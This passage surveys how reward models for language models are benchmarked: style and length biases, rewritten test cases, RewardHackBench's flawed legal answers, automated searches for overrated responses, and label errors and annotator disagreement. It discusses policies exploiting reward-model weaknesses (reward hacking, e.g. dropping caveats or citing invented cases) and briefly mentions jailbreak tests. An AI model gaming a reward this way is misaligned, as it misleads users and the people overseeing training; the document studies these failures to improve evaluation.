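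| | Wrong: short | Wrong: detailed | Wrong: Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right: short | 83.61 | 3.83 | 2.19 |
| Right: detailed | 99.45 | 66.12 | 49.73 |
| Right: Markdown | 100.00 | 80.33 | 66.67 |

The three cells below the diagonal are easy comparisons, where the right response has the more elaborate style. They average (99.45 + 100.00 + 80.33) / 3 = 93.3%. The cells on the diagonal are normal comparisons, where both responses have the same style. They average 72.1%. The three cells above the diagonal are hard comparisons, where the wrong response has the more elaborate style. They average (3.83 + 2.19 + 49.73) / 3 = 18.6%.

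The individual cells also show that length affects this model much more than formatting does. When both responses are detailed plain text, the model gets 66.12% right. Adding Markdown to the wrong response lowers its accuracy to 49.73%, while shortening the right response instead lowers it to 3.83%.

In 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B had the best overall score among nearly 40 models, 70.1%, but got only 46.6% of the hard comparisons right. It did even worse on the hard comparisons in mathematics (28.4%) and code (30.7%).

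### Scores in 2026

Overall scores have risen by a few points in recent papers. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter generative model that lists the differences between two responses before judging them. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 75.7% for a model that writes its own criteria first. Both models score above 92% on safety but below 65% on code. The papers compare them mostly with older systems such as GPT-4o (72.5%), so the strongest current models may well score higher.

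The main results are averages over all three difficulty levels, which can hide a strong bias towards one style. A rule that always picked the plainer response would get every hard comparison right and every easy one wrong. The table shows how much models with similar averages can differ on individual difficulty levels.

| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
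| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B reward model (2026) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| The same Gemma model with reweighted training data (2026) | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 |

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports the two Gemma results. The team estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs affected the model's performance on easy, normal and hard comparisons, then gave more weight to the pairs that helped with the hard ones. On *RM-Bench*, hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and easy accuracy fell by 14.0. Because the team had used *RM-Bench* to choose the weights, the gain in hard accuracy wasn't measured on an independent test. Accuracy on *RewardBench 2*, which the team also consulted while tuning the method, fell from 77.4% to 76.0%.

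The gain was also uneven. Hard accuracy rose from 29.9% to 65.9% on chat but stayed at about 29% on code. On prompts that sound dangerous but are harmless, easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The right response to these prompts is a full answer and the wrong one is a short refusal, so a model that has learned not to favor longer responses loses a useful cue.

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in existing methods, which consistently raised hard scores and lowered easy ones. *SteerRM* (2026) describes a method that suppresses the parts of a model's internal activity that respond to formatting. On a Gemma-based reward model, it raised hard accuracy from 39.1% to 44.8%, which is still below chance, and left normal accuracy almost unchanged.

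### Whether the label survives

All of these results depend on the original label still being correct after the rewrite. A rewrite can damage the text so badly that neither response is better, which was the concern about LeVine and colleagues' random word changes. It can also leave the text readable but change which response a person would prefer.

Wu and colleagues make their controlled changes with templates designed to preserve meaning. For three of the naturalistic changes, including translation into Spanish and back, they require a similarity of at least 0.7 between the language model embeddings of the old and new texts. They compare rankings instead of raw scores because adding ten quotation marks may make a response look worse but should affect both responses equally. For paraphrases, they rely on instructions to the language model and small manual checks, and they acknowledge that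 nothing strictly guarantees the same meaning.

High similarity to the original doesn't guarantee that a rewritten response still answers the question. In one published example, converting the text to speech and back changed "Dolphin and shark" to "Dolphin in Shark". A reader could reasonably doubt that this names two animals. Paraphrasing is also risky when exact wording matters. If the user asked for an answer without the letter "u", a faithful paraphrase could easily include one.

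A short calculation shows how much damage it would take to explain the results. Suppose a reward model is 90% accurate, its verdicts don't change, and rewriting reverses the correct preference in a share m of the pairs, chosen at random. Its measured accuracy becomes

0.9·(1 − m) + 0.1·m = 0.9 − 0.8m

Paraphrasing lowered the models' accuracy by about 8 to 16 points. For bad labels alone to explain this drop, rewriting would have to reverse the correct label in 10% to 20% of pairs, or make 20% to 40% of pairs meaningless, where the model would be right half the time. Small manual checks would probably reveal damage on that scale, but they could miss a few per cent of bad labels, which might account for some of the drop. Bad labels are a much less plausible explanation for a fall from 96% to 10%.

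The look-alike letters provide the cleanest test. A person sees no difference, so the original label clearly still applies, yet GRM-Llama3-8B's accuracy fell almost to chance. The encoded prompts are less convincing because few people could read them without decoding them, so a failure may only show that the model can't decode. The published example for the two-place code also wrongly describes it as moving each letter 13 places. If the models received the same instructions, this mistake could explain some of the drop in accuracy.

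Other labels are correct only if one accepts a particular rule. The jailbreak test assumes that a model should still refuse when the user asks it to play a character with no ethical limits, and most developers would agree. The label is less clear in the test that puts the chosen response above the prompt, because that response then repeats text the user said to ignore, and some readers might rate it lower.

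For *RM-Bench*, annotators checked that the original chat answers were correct and that the inserted errors were present. Programs tested the code, and the mathematical answers were compared with known ones. But GPT-4o wrote the plain and short versions, and Liu, Yao and colleagues don't describe checking these separately. A short version could leave out the sentence that contained the error, which would make the "wrong" response correct. This can't have happened in most chat cases, because FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM picked the response labelled correct in 83.61% of the short pairs.

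A greater difficulty is that people may not prefer the correct response. In the chat domain, the short correct responses average 40 tokens and the detailed wrong ones average 406. Someone who wants a quick fact should choose the short one, but someone who asked for a full explanation might prefer the detailed one despite its one wrong word, at least if they can spot the mistake. The hard label is a sound judgment of accuracy, but the benchmark doesn't show that people would make the same choice.

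The size of the chat set is also unclear. The paper's text gives 183 cases, which fits the percentages in the matrix above, but one of its tables lists 129. *AdaJudge* (2026) gives a total of about 1,330 cases for the whole benchmark, which fits the smaller figure. The first chat scores and recent ones may therefore come from different sets.

The most direct check on labels is to show people the rewritten pairs without the old labels and ask them which response is better. The native speakers who checked *M-RewardBench* initially disagreed with some of the old labels.

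### Inconsistent verdicts and rare cases

If rewriting a test case leaves the correct label unchanged but reverses the reward model's ranking of the two responses, the model is inconsistent on that case, because both rankings can't be right. The reversal shows a failure on rare cases only if the rewritten form is rare and occurs in actual use.

Many of the changes don't meet both conditions. Typos, Markdown and short answers occur in use but are common. Ten quotation marks around a prompt are certainly rare, but perhaps nobody writes that way. Jailbreaks and look-alike letters are better candidates. Wu and colleagues took their jailbreaks from a public collection, and they note that look-alike letters are likely in text extracted from scanned images. But they did not measure how often any of the 28 forms appears in user traffic or training data, so *reWordBench* can't show that a form is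 rare by any of the definitions given earlier.

The policy also affects which inputs a reward model receives in use. If the reward model favours code with "# good" after every line, reinforcement learning could make such comments common, even though hardly any programmer writes them today. This is a reason to take failures on odd responses more seriously than failures on equally odd prompts, which the policy can't change.

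Defenders of rewriting can reply that the exact form of a test hardly matters, because a shortcut exposed by a small change will also fail on natural cases. One such shortcut is favouring longer responses. Wang, Donoway and Murfet cite earlier work which found that people chose the longer response in 56% to 63% of pairs in open preference datasets. A reward model that has learned to favour length will tend to fail whenever the shorter response is right, whether or not anyone has rewritten the test case.

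The best evidence for this reply comes from *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026), which tested five scalar models on the hard comparisons in *RM-Bench* and on human-labelled pairs from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. In the Arena pairs, people preferred one response even though style favoured the other.

| Model | *RM-Bench* hard | Arena pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 60.0% | 22.9% |
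| InternLM2-7B | 58.3% | 50.7% |
| GRM-Llama3.1-8B | 50.9% | 34.1% |
| GRM-Llama3.2-3B | 48.9% | 36.2% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 44.6% | 20.3% |

Four of the five models scored well below chance on the natural pairs, so the weakness is not limited to text that GPT-4o has restyled. The team then edited the final layer of each model to make it less sensitive to attributes such as length and confidence. They learned the edits from a separate preference dataset, using rewrites that made responses longer or shorter. The edits raised accuracy by an average of 8.3 points on the hard comparisons and 18.0 on the Arena pairs, as one would expect if the same shortcut caused both kinds of failure.

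The team selected the Arena pairs because style and preference conflict in them, so the scores don't measure how often such conflicts arise, and a model with a new bias towards plain responses would also score better. The two tests also rank individual models differently. The Skywork model did best on the hard comparisons but second worst on the Arena pairs, so *RM-Bench* is a doubtful predictor of how a given model will handle natural conflicts.

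The experiment with paraphrases also gives some support to the reply, since training on one kind of change reduced the loss from others. Wu and colleagues used the regularised model to pick the best of 64 responses, and its picks beat the standard model's in up to 59% of comparisons. The prompts were ordinary, though, and the judge was Llama-3-70B, which had also written the paraphrases used in training.

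None of these studies tests natural cases shown to be rare. An evaluator with access to a chat log could find real prompts with the same feature as the rewritten cases, such as look-alike letters from scanned documents, and measure how often they occur. People would label the responses, and the evaluator would compare the reward model's accuracy on these prompts with its accuracy on ordinary prompts of similar difficulty. If real look-alike letters lowered the model's accuracy about as much as artificial ones, the rewritten cases would be a good substitute for natural cases with that feature. Reward Auditor, which a later section covers, adds a statistical test for whether a perturbation has a real effect.

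## Writing cases that target a known failure

The rewrites in the previous section don't change which response is better. An evaluator who suspects a particular weakness can instead damage a good response in one chosen way and check whether the reward model still scores the original higher. For example, to test whether a reward model favors legal citations even when they are fake, the evaluator can take a sound legal answer and write a second version that cites an invented case. The two versions should match in length, structure and tone, because otherwise a wrong choice could have some other cause.

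### RewardHackBench

In *HARVE*, Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 such pairs, 784 of which concern law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys admitted in New York drafted or revised the questions and good answers, starting from examples by language models and from existing legal benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to include one type of flaw. Under an attorney's supervision, three American law students checked that the good answer was correct, that the flaw was present but not obvious, and that the rewrite hadn't introduced other errors.

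The remaining 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older test of whether models can tell which response follows an instruction. They also make up most of the Chat Hard section of *RewardBench*. The table lists all 13 types of flaw, with the LLMBar types in the last five rows. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy among eight open scalar models, where accuracy is the percentage of test pairs in which the model scored the good response higher.

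| Flaw | Pairs | What the flawed response does | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up sources | 89 | Cites invented cases | 33.9–98.4 |
| Legalese padding | 99 | Keeps the conclusion but adds legal jargon | 60.9–87.0 |
| Citation inflation | 96 | Adds citations that don't support the point | 46.3–95.5 |
| Missing elements | 100 | Omits one part of a legal test | 45.7–78.6 |
| Burden inversion | 100 | Says the wrong party has to prove the case | 87.1–100 |
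| User-aligned reasoning | 100 | Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 51.4–98.6 |
| Safety disclaimers | 100 | Gives legal disclaimers instead of an answer | 64.3–98.6 |
| Hedge stripping | 100 | Removes proper caveats such as "generally" | 21.4–77.1 |
| Neighbor drift | 134 | Answers a similar but different prompt | 44.8–90.3 |
| Instruction drift | 92 | Follows an altered instruction | 43.5–95.7 |
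| Confident errors | 47 | States wrong facts fluently | 61.7–80.9 |
| Subtle errors | 100 | Contains naturally occurring mistakes | 88.0–95.0 |
| Crafted distractors | 46 | Is engaging but ignores the instruction | 43.5–87.0 |

In a published example, a tenant facing eviction asks about defences and what steps to take. The flawed answer cites an apparently invented Pennsylvania case and a section of the California Civil Code. It also omits most of the practical steps in the good answer, such as filing a response with the court on time and attending hearings. A reward model could score the good answer higher because of those steps alone, so this pair is a weaker test for fake sources than it appears.

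The flawed legal responses have on average 1.01 times as many words as the good ones, so a general preference for long or short answers shouldn't affect the scores much. But reward models process text as tokens, and citations use a lot of them. In the 19 citation-inflation pairs that Liu and colleagues set aside for training, the flawed responses were about 41 tokens longer on average, measured with one Skywork model's tokenizer, and none was within five tokens of the good response's length. For hedge stripping, 17 of the 20 training pairs were within five tokens, so length can't explain much of the result there.

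### What the averages conceal

The eight models averaged between 67.5% and 84.1% on the 967 test pairs. In the table below, the columns for legal and LLMBar pairs are calculated from the published scores for each flaw.

| Model | Size | Average | Legal pairs | LLMBar pairs | Worst flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5 | 71 | 63 | Made-up sources, 33.9 |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0 | 74 | 65 | Instruction drift, 45.7 |
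| GRM-Llama3.2 | 3B | 74.2 | 66 | 85 | Hedge stripping, 21.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8 | 82 | 83 | Citation inflation, 65.7 |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0 | 81 | 58 | Crafted distractors, 43.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM | 8B | 71.8 | 78 | 64 | Hedge stripping, 40.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1 | 80 | 89 | Legalese padding, 60.9 |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9 | 83 | 76 | Missing elements, 61.4 |

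GRM-Llama3.2-3B preferred the response without caveats in 55 of the 70 hedge-stripping pairs. This is a small sample, and a later section gives the uncertainty. The failure is hard to see in the model's average because these pairs make up only 7% of the test, so getting all 70 right would raise the average by less than six points. High scores elsewhere also offset the failure. GRM and five of the other models got every burden-inversion pair right, which raises their averages without separating them.

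The same model scored 98.6% when the flawed response offered disclaimers in place of an answer. A simple preference for direct statements would produce both results, because it favors the right response over disclaimers but the wrong one when caveats are needed. Testing GRM only on disclaimers would have missed its failure on the other cases.

Larger models tended to have higher averages, with a rank correlation of about 0.6 over the eight models, but models of the same size could score very differently. GRM-Llama3.2-3B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B both started from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, yet the Skywork model scored 75.7% on hedge stripping and the GRM model scored 21.4%. The difference must come from how their developers trained them.

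In Liu and colleagues' results, the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 beat each of two smaller Skywork models on six types of flaw, lost on five and tied on two, though they write that it did worse than both on most types. It also got the most legal pairs right, 453 of 548, one more than the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model. Its average is lower mainly because it did badly on neighbor drift and instruction drift, which make up nearly a quarter of the test pairs.

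The average score could badly mislead someone choosing a reward model for legal work. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B leads RM-Mistral-7B by 13 points overall, but on the legal pairs it got 441 right and RM-Mistral got 442. The whole lead comes from LLMBar pairs, which have been part of *RewardBench* since 2024. Developers sometimes use *RewardBench* scores to decide which version of a model to keep, so those pairs may no longer be an independent test.

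### Simpler sets and overcorrection

PreferenceHack, a benchmark from Chai, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment*, tests three cruder biases. Each has 920 test pairs and 80 examples that show a model what the test wants. GPT-4o-mini wrote all the biased responses. (Three further sets apply the same biases to image captions.)

- For length, a short human summary of a Reddit post competes with a repetitive one that adds no facts.
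- For format, a preferred chatbot reply competes with a rejected reply rewritten as an unhelpful list.
- For positivity, an ordinary answer competes with a flattering version that leaves out the useful information.

As a judge, GPT-4o chose the intended response in 3.9% of the length pairs, 48.0% of the format pairs and 92.4% of the positivity pairs. The 3.9% is too far below chance to be random error, so GPT-4o must have consistently favoured the longer summaries.

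It is less clear whether that rule is wrong. The main text says the long responses keep the factual errors of an incorrect answer, but the supplement describes them as verbose summaries of the original post, written under instructions not to add new facts. Most are therefore probably accurate. Some readers might prefer five repetitive sentences to a very short summary that leaves something out, so the label depends on valuing brevity. When Chai and colleagues used the training examples to adjust the internal activations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, its score on the length pairs rose from 1.4% to 78.4%. The model could evidently detect the difference once it had been adjusted using examples of which response to prefer.

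As with the hard comparisons in *RM-Bench*, a model biased against long answers would do very well on the length pairs. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) show why this is a problem in *One Bias After Another*. They paired incorrect solutions to school mathematics questions with correct ones that were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older DeBERTa reward model favoured the padded solutions. Several newer models had the reverse bias, preferring the wrong solution more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had trained them on data curated to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

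The same study supports the hedge-stripping result. Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers on four sets of questions. All five reward models they tested tended to score a direct wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, and accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged. The bias against hedging therefore extends beyond legal text and GPT-5-mini's rewrites. However, their hedge describes the speaker's confidence, while "generally" in a legal answer may be part of the law.

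### Searching for failures automatically

Written test sets only cover weaknesses that somebody suspected. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, 2025) instead trained a language model to find responses that one reward model scores high and another scores very low. This disagreement suggests that the response is unfamiliar and that the first model has overrated it. People or other language models then compared each response with an ordinary one.

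The search worked on three of the strongest reward models of the time. Human judges confirmed the error in 100% of the sampled cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to text without punctuation. An evaluator would probably not have listed all three weaknesses in advance.

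Language models were less reliable than people at confirming the errors. For the 70B reward model, Llama 405B confirmed 24% of the errors the search found, while people confirmed 83%. A benchmark that used Llama 405B to check its labels would have discarded most of these cases.

Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of the cases they found to a reward model's training data and repeated the process. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded against the model, though the model may still have errors that this search doesn't find. The method can't find responses that both reward models overrate. The cases also lack variety, which the team suspects is why adding more than about 1,000 made the resulting policy worse.

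Searches can also produce text that nobody would write. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a search guided by the reward model's own scores. Widening the search exposed more errors but made the responses less readable, so the team kept it narrow.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) searches for describable habits in a reward model instead of individual responses. The team trained a language model to explain why a reward model preferred one response to another, then tested each explanation by adding the supposed feature to the losing response and removing it from the winning one. For RM-Mistral-7B, at most 45% of the explanations passed both tests. The team identified six suspicious habits from 50 pairs, such as rewarding padding, firmer wording and precise-looking statements of uncertainty.

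Retraining the model on pairs whose rejected responses had these features raised its RewardHackBench average from 70.2% to 78.7%. But retraining it on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised the average to 76.2%, so most of the gain didn't depend on targeting those features.

### Traces of the model that wrote the cases

In the legal part of RewardHackBench, GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed response in every pair, and the attorneys drafted or revised the good one. A reward model that favors GPT-5-mini's phrasing would therefore lose points for reasons unrelated to the law, and one that penalizes it would gain them. Such a bias is plausible, because Fein and colleagues found that reward models raise or lower scores depending on how closely a response resembles the style of particular language models.

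PreferenceHack raises a similar concern, because GPT-4o was judging text written by a smaller model from the same family. But a bias towards its own family's style can't be the main reason GPT-4o scored only 3.9% on length, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored even lower.

A test set with many authors can also contain traces of how it was built. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that looks for superficial features separating chosen from rejected responses. In the Focus domain of *RewardBench 2*, where the wrong responses answer an altered prompt, nine of the ten strongest features were properties such as length and formatting rather than words. The program found no significant features in Precise Instruction Following, where one model writes all four responses to a prompt. A reward model could use the features the program found, but the analysis doesn't show that any does.

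A good control is to have the same model rewrite both responses and add the flaw to only one, much as Huang and colleagues did in their experiment on long responses. For RewardHackBench, GPT-5-mini would also paraphrase the attorneys' answer without adding a flaw, so that its writing habits appear in both responses.

### Choosing cases because a model fails them

A benchmark built from one reward model's failures would favour its competitors. Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently. If an evaluator tests both on cases that the first gets wrong, the first scores 0% and the second 90%, although they are equally good. In practice the errors will overlap, which reduces the distortion, but Bukharin and colleagues found little overlap. Cases found with the Skywork model transferred only weakly, and cases found with either Nemotron model didn't transfer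 to the other.

Choosing the types of flaw on one set of cases and measuring accuracy on another avoids exaggerating a model's weaknesses. Liu and colleagues did this in developing a method for repairing reward models. For each model, they picked the three or four legal flaws it had handled worst in the training pairs. On those flaws, the models got about 54% of the training pairs right and 62% of the separate test pairs. GRM got none of its 20 hedge-stripping pairs right in training and 21.4% in the test. Some of the training failures were bad luck, so reporting training accuracy would have made the models look weaker than they were.

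### How often the failures matter

Neither a targeted set nor a search measures how often a failure occurs in use. GRM preferred the stripped response in 79% of hedge-stripping pairs. If 1% of the comparisons it makes on some service are between a response with proper caveats and one without, this weakness causes errors in about 0.8% of all comparisons, and if the share is 20%, in about 16%. RewardHackBench doesn't measure that share. Likewise, the 100% result for the Skywork model means that people confirmed all the sampled errors, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary responses the model misjudges.

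Defenders of targeted tests reply that a failure's frequency in ordinary use understates the risk, because training pushes the policy toward high-scoring responses and can make rare ones common, as with the "# good" code comments described earlier.

Bukharin and colleagues trained ordinary policies for three times as long as it took to get the best results, without directing them towards errors. People confirmed that the reward model had misjudged 18% to 24% of the sampled responses, compared with 79% to 100% for the dedicated search. Swapping words for synonyms gave 13% to 20%, so optimisation may account for only a small share of the errors found with the longer training.

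The results of retraining are better evidence for the reply. When the reward model was trained on the cases from the search, a policy kept improving for two to three times as many steps as it did with an ordinary reward model. Rare errors had apparently been limiting the training. The improvement barely showed in the reward model's score on *RewardBench*, which rose from 83.3 to 84.0.

The reply is probably strongest for flaws that a policy can reach with small changes. Text without punctuation is far from what a language model normally writes, so the usual KL penalty would discourage it. Deleting "generally" from a legal answer changes only one word, so the penalty would discourage it much less. Liu and colleagues didn't train policies against any of their eight models, so it isn't known whether a policy trained on GRM's scores would learn to drop its caveats.

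## Labelling cases on which people disagree or few can judge

A test pair can expose a reward model's mistake only if the pair is labelled correctly. Some rare cases are hard to label because few people know the answer, such as whether a house buyer has to help repair a parish church. Others are hard because people disagree. For example, two people may each clearly prefer a different email from the same pair. A labelling method that works for the church question can fail for the emails, so the method limits which rare cases a benchmark can include.

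### Five ways to set the correct answer

| Method | Rare cases it can label | Where it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of ordinary labellers | Unusual requests that most people can judge | Specialist questions and minority preferences |
| Experts | Specialist questions with a settled answer | Matters of taste, and fields with few experts |
| A program | Cases with a rule or an answer that code can check | Qualities that the rule doesn't capture |
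| Agreement between language models | Many cases at once, on subjects the models know | Mistakes that the models share |
| The person's own choice | Preferences that few people hold | Facts that the person can't check |

A majority vote improves on a single labeller only if each labeller is more likely to be right than wrong. If each has a 75% chance of being right, independently of the others, a majority of five is right 90% of the time. Suppose only 40% of people would pick the correct answer about church repairs, because the reassuring answer sounds more natural. A majority of five would be right only 32% of the time, and hiring more labellers would lower that further.

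Ratings can go wrong in this way in practice. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) searched for faulty ratings in HelpSteer2, where people score responses from 0 to 4. They paired top-scoring responses with similar ones that scored below 2, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro whether both contained the same flaw. Gemini found a shared flaw in 18 of the 70 pairs their method had flagged, and in 4 of 70 in a random comparison group. The flaws included invented citations and wrong dates. The team suggests that raters favour fluent, well-formatted text even when it is false.

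Experts can catch such errors in their own field, as the attorneys did for RewardHackBench, but their time is expensive, so many benchmarks have language models produce the labels and people check them. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026), which tests reward models on long research reports, ranks the reports by scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini. It excludes pairs more than 10 points apart on a 100-point scale to keep the test hard, but a small scoring error can easily reverse the order of a close pair. Three annotators with PhDs also ranked the reports for each task and discussed any differences until they agreed.

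Requiring several models to agree on a label removes only the errors that they don't all share. If two judges are each wrong on 20% of pairs and their errors are independent, they agree on 68% of pairs, and about 6% of the labels they agree on are wrong. If they make the same errors, they agree on every pair, and 20% of the labels are wrong.

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) used language models to label pairs of trajectories, which are records of the steps an AI agent takes to complete a task. A panel of models scored the trajectories, another judging pass compared them directly, and the team kept only pairs on which the results were consistent. No model both wrote and judged trajectories. Two people then judged a sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.71 to 0.86 (0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). The two people mostly agreed with each other, but the kappa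 alone doesn't show whether they agreed with the models' labels.

When the aim is to learn what one person wants, other people's disagreement doesn't make that person's choice wrong. But the choice is weak evidence about which answer is correct, because the person may lack the knowledge to judge. For example, someone who knows no law can't recognise an invented court case.

### What wrong labels do to a score

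Let a be the share of pairs on which a reward model prefers the truly better response, and let e be the share of pairs with a wrong label. If the label errors are independent of the model's errors, its measured accuracy is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

The first term covers pairs on which the model and the label are both right, and the second covers pairs on which both are wrong and so agree by accident.

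| True accuracy | Measured with 5% wrong labels | Measured with 25% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 70% |
| 80% | 77% | 65% |
| 60% | 59% | 55% |

Suppose a reward model is right 90% of the time on both common and rare cases. If 5% of the common labels and 25% of the rare ones are wrong, its measured accuracy will be 16 points lower on the rare cases, solely because of the labels. Wrong labels also make real differences between models look smaller. At 25% error, two models whose true accuracies are 10 points apart will appear only 5 points apart.

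An evaluator who knows the error rate can recover the true accuracy from the measured accuracy m:

a = (m − e) / (1 − 2e)

The correction is very sensitive to the label error rate e when labels are poor. If measured accuracy is 70%, an error rate of 20% implies a true accuracy of 83%, while an error rate of 30% implies 100%. A rough guess at the error rate therefore isn't good enough to show whether the model has a problem.

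If the errors are not independent, the range is even wider. With 25% wrong labels, a model that is truly 90% accurate could score as low as 65% if every wrong label falls on a pair it judged correctly, or as high as 85% if wrong labels fall on every pair it misjudged.

### Audits of reward model benchmarks

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, four of which test reward models and judges. They ran 114 models on 20,986 questions and used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ, and fits a curve to each question for the probability that a model's answer matches the label:

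P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−k(θ − b)))

Here c is the rate for very weak models, d is the rate that very strong models approach, b is the question's difficulty and k is the steepness of the curve. On a hard question, strong models match the label more often than weak ones if the label is correct, and less often if it is wrong. Land and Bikel fitted each curve twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the questions for which d = 0 fitted better.

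They flagged 874 questions, about 5% of those they fitted. GPT-5.4 weighed the judgments of several strong models and classed 81% of the flagged questions as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others.

| Test set | How its builders set the labels | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| *RM-Bench*, hard chat | Inserted errors into a correct answer, with human checks | 32% |
| *RewardBench 2*, Precise Instruction Following | A program tests the added rule | 21% |
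| *RewardBench*, Chat | Existing human preferences, filtered by hand | 13% |
| *RM-Bench*, hard code | Tests that run the programs | 12% |
| *RewardBench 2*, Factuality | Two language models agree | 10% |
| *RewardBench 2*, Safety | GPT-4o applies criteria, people check about half | 7% |
| *RM-Bench*, hard mathematics | Comparison with the known answer | 3% |
| *RewardBench*, Reasoning | Program tests and step-by-step labels for mathematics | Under 1% |

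Program checks are among both the best and the worst ways to label these cases. A program can verify that a response avoids the letter "u", but it can't measure how good the response is. When Land and Bikel read flagged cases, they often found that the chosen response followed a surface rule while a rejected one served the user's purpose better. If all the flagged labels in Precise Instruction Following were wrong, a perfect judge would score about 79%, so the 76.1% that DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached with a written guide would be close to the maximum.

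The 32% for hard chat is more difficult to interpret. If every flagged label there were wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 64%. But these pairs set a short correct answer against an elaborate wrong one because many models favor detail. A bias shared by strong models would produce the same pattern as a wrong label, and GPT-5.4 might have that bias too. Land and Bikel acknowledge that they can't rule out biases common to the whole panel. Anyone who thinks accuracy should outweigh detail could accept the labels and conclude that the models are wrong.

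The audit is also least informative where few people can judge. One of the seven benchmarks, GPQA Diamond, consists of science questions written by experts. Land and Bikel treated its labels as correct when they checked their method, because those labels are hard to assess without expertise.

One reward model clearly violates the independence assumption. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with 78% of the suspect labels in the preference benchmarks, while its peers agreed with 38%. Its training data may have overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it to them. Land and Bikel couldn't tell which because the training data aren't public. In either case, the wrong labels may have raised this model's score while lowering those of other models.

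Other evidence suggests that *RewardBench*'s labels are good. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), PhD students in natural language processing relabelled 50 of the cases that the study's ten best models most often got wrong. Wrong labels should be unusually common among such cases, yet the majority vote of three annotators matched the benchmark's label in 98% of them. With only 50 cases, the true error rate in this group could still be around 10%. The result is fairly close to Land and Bikel's, since they flagged only about 4% of *RewardBench* overall.

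An automatic audit can flag a rare preference as an error. Song and colleagues compare each preference pair with the 15 pairs whose prompts are most similar, and look for labels that conflict with those of the neighbours. To protect unusual prompts, they keep any pair that is among the 15 neighbours of at most one other pair. But the person who wants an email without a greeting has made an ordinary request, and many similar requests come from people who chose the opposite. The safeguard would not cover that pair, so the audit might well flag it.

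### Why annotators disagree

The formula above assumes that every pair has a right answer. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined how often this assumption is doubtful, using two datasets in which several people judged each pair. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Annotators preferred different responses in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs with only ties or slight preferences. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

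The team read samples of these disputed pairs and sorted the disagreements by cause. One pair can have several causes.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poetry | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Different views of safety | 16% | 0% |
| Different views of what the model can do | 4% | 4% |
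| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Factual or other errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One of the unclear requests was "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response introduced itself as a database server, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited. Both responses follow reasonable readings of the request, so adding a third annotator wouldn't make either wrong.

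Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, since errors in the responses contributed to only 14% to 24% of them. The exact percentages are uncertain because the team inferred the causes by reading the pairs, and its members agreed only moderately with one another (kappa of about 0.59). Still, an evaluator who counted every minority vote as a label error would greatly overstate e.

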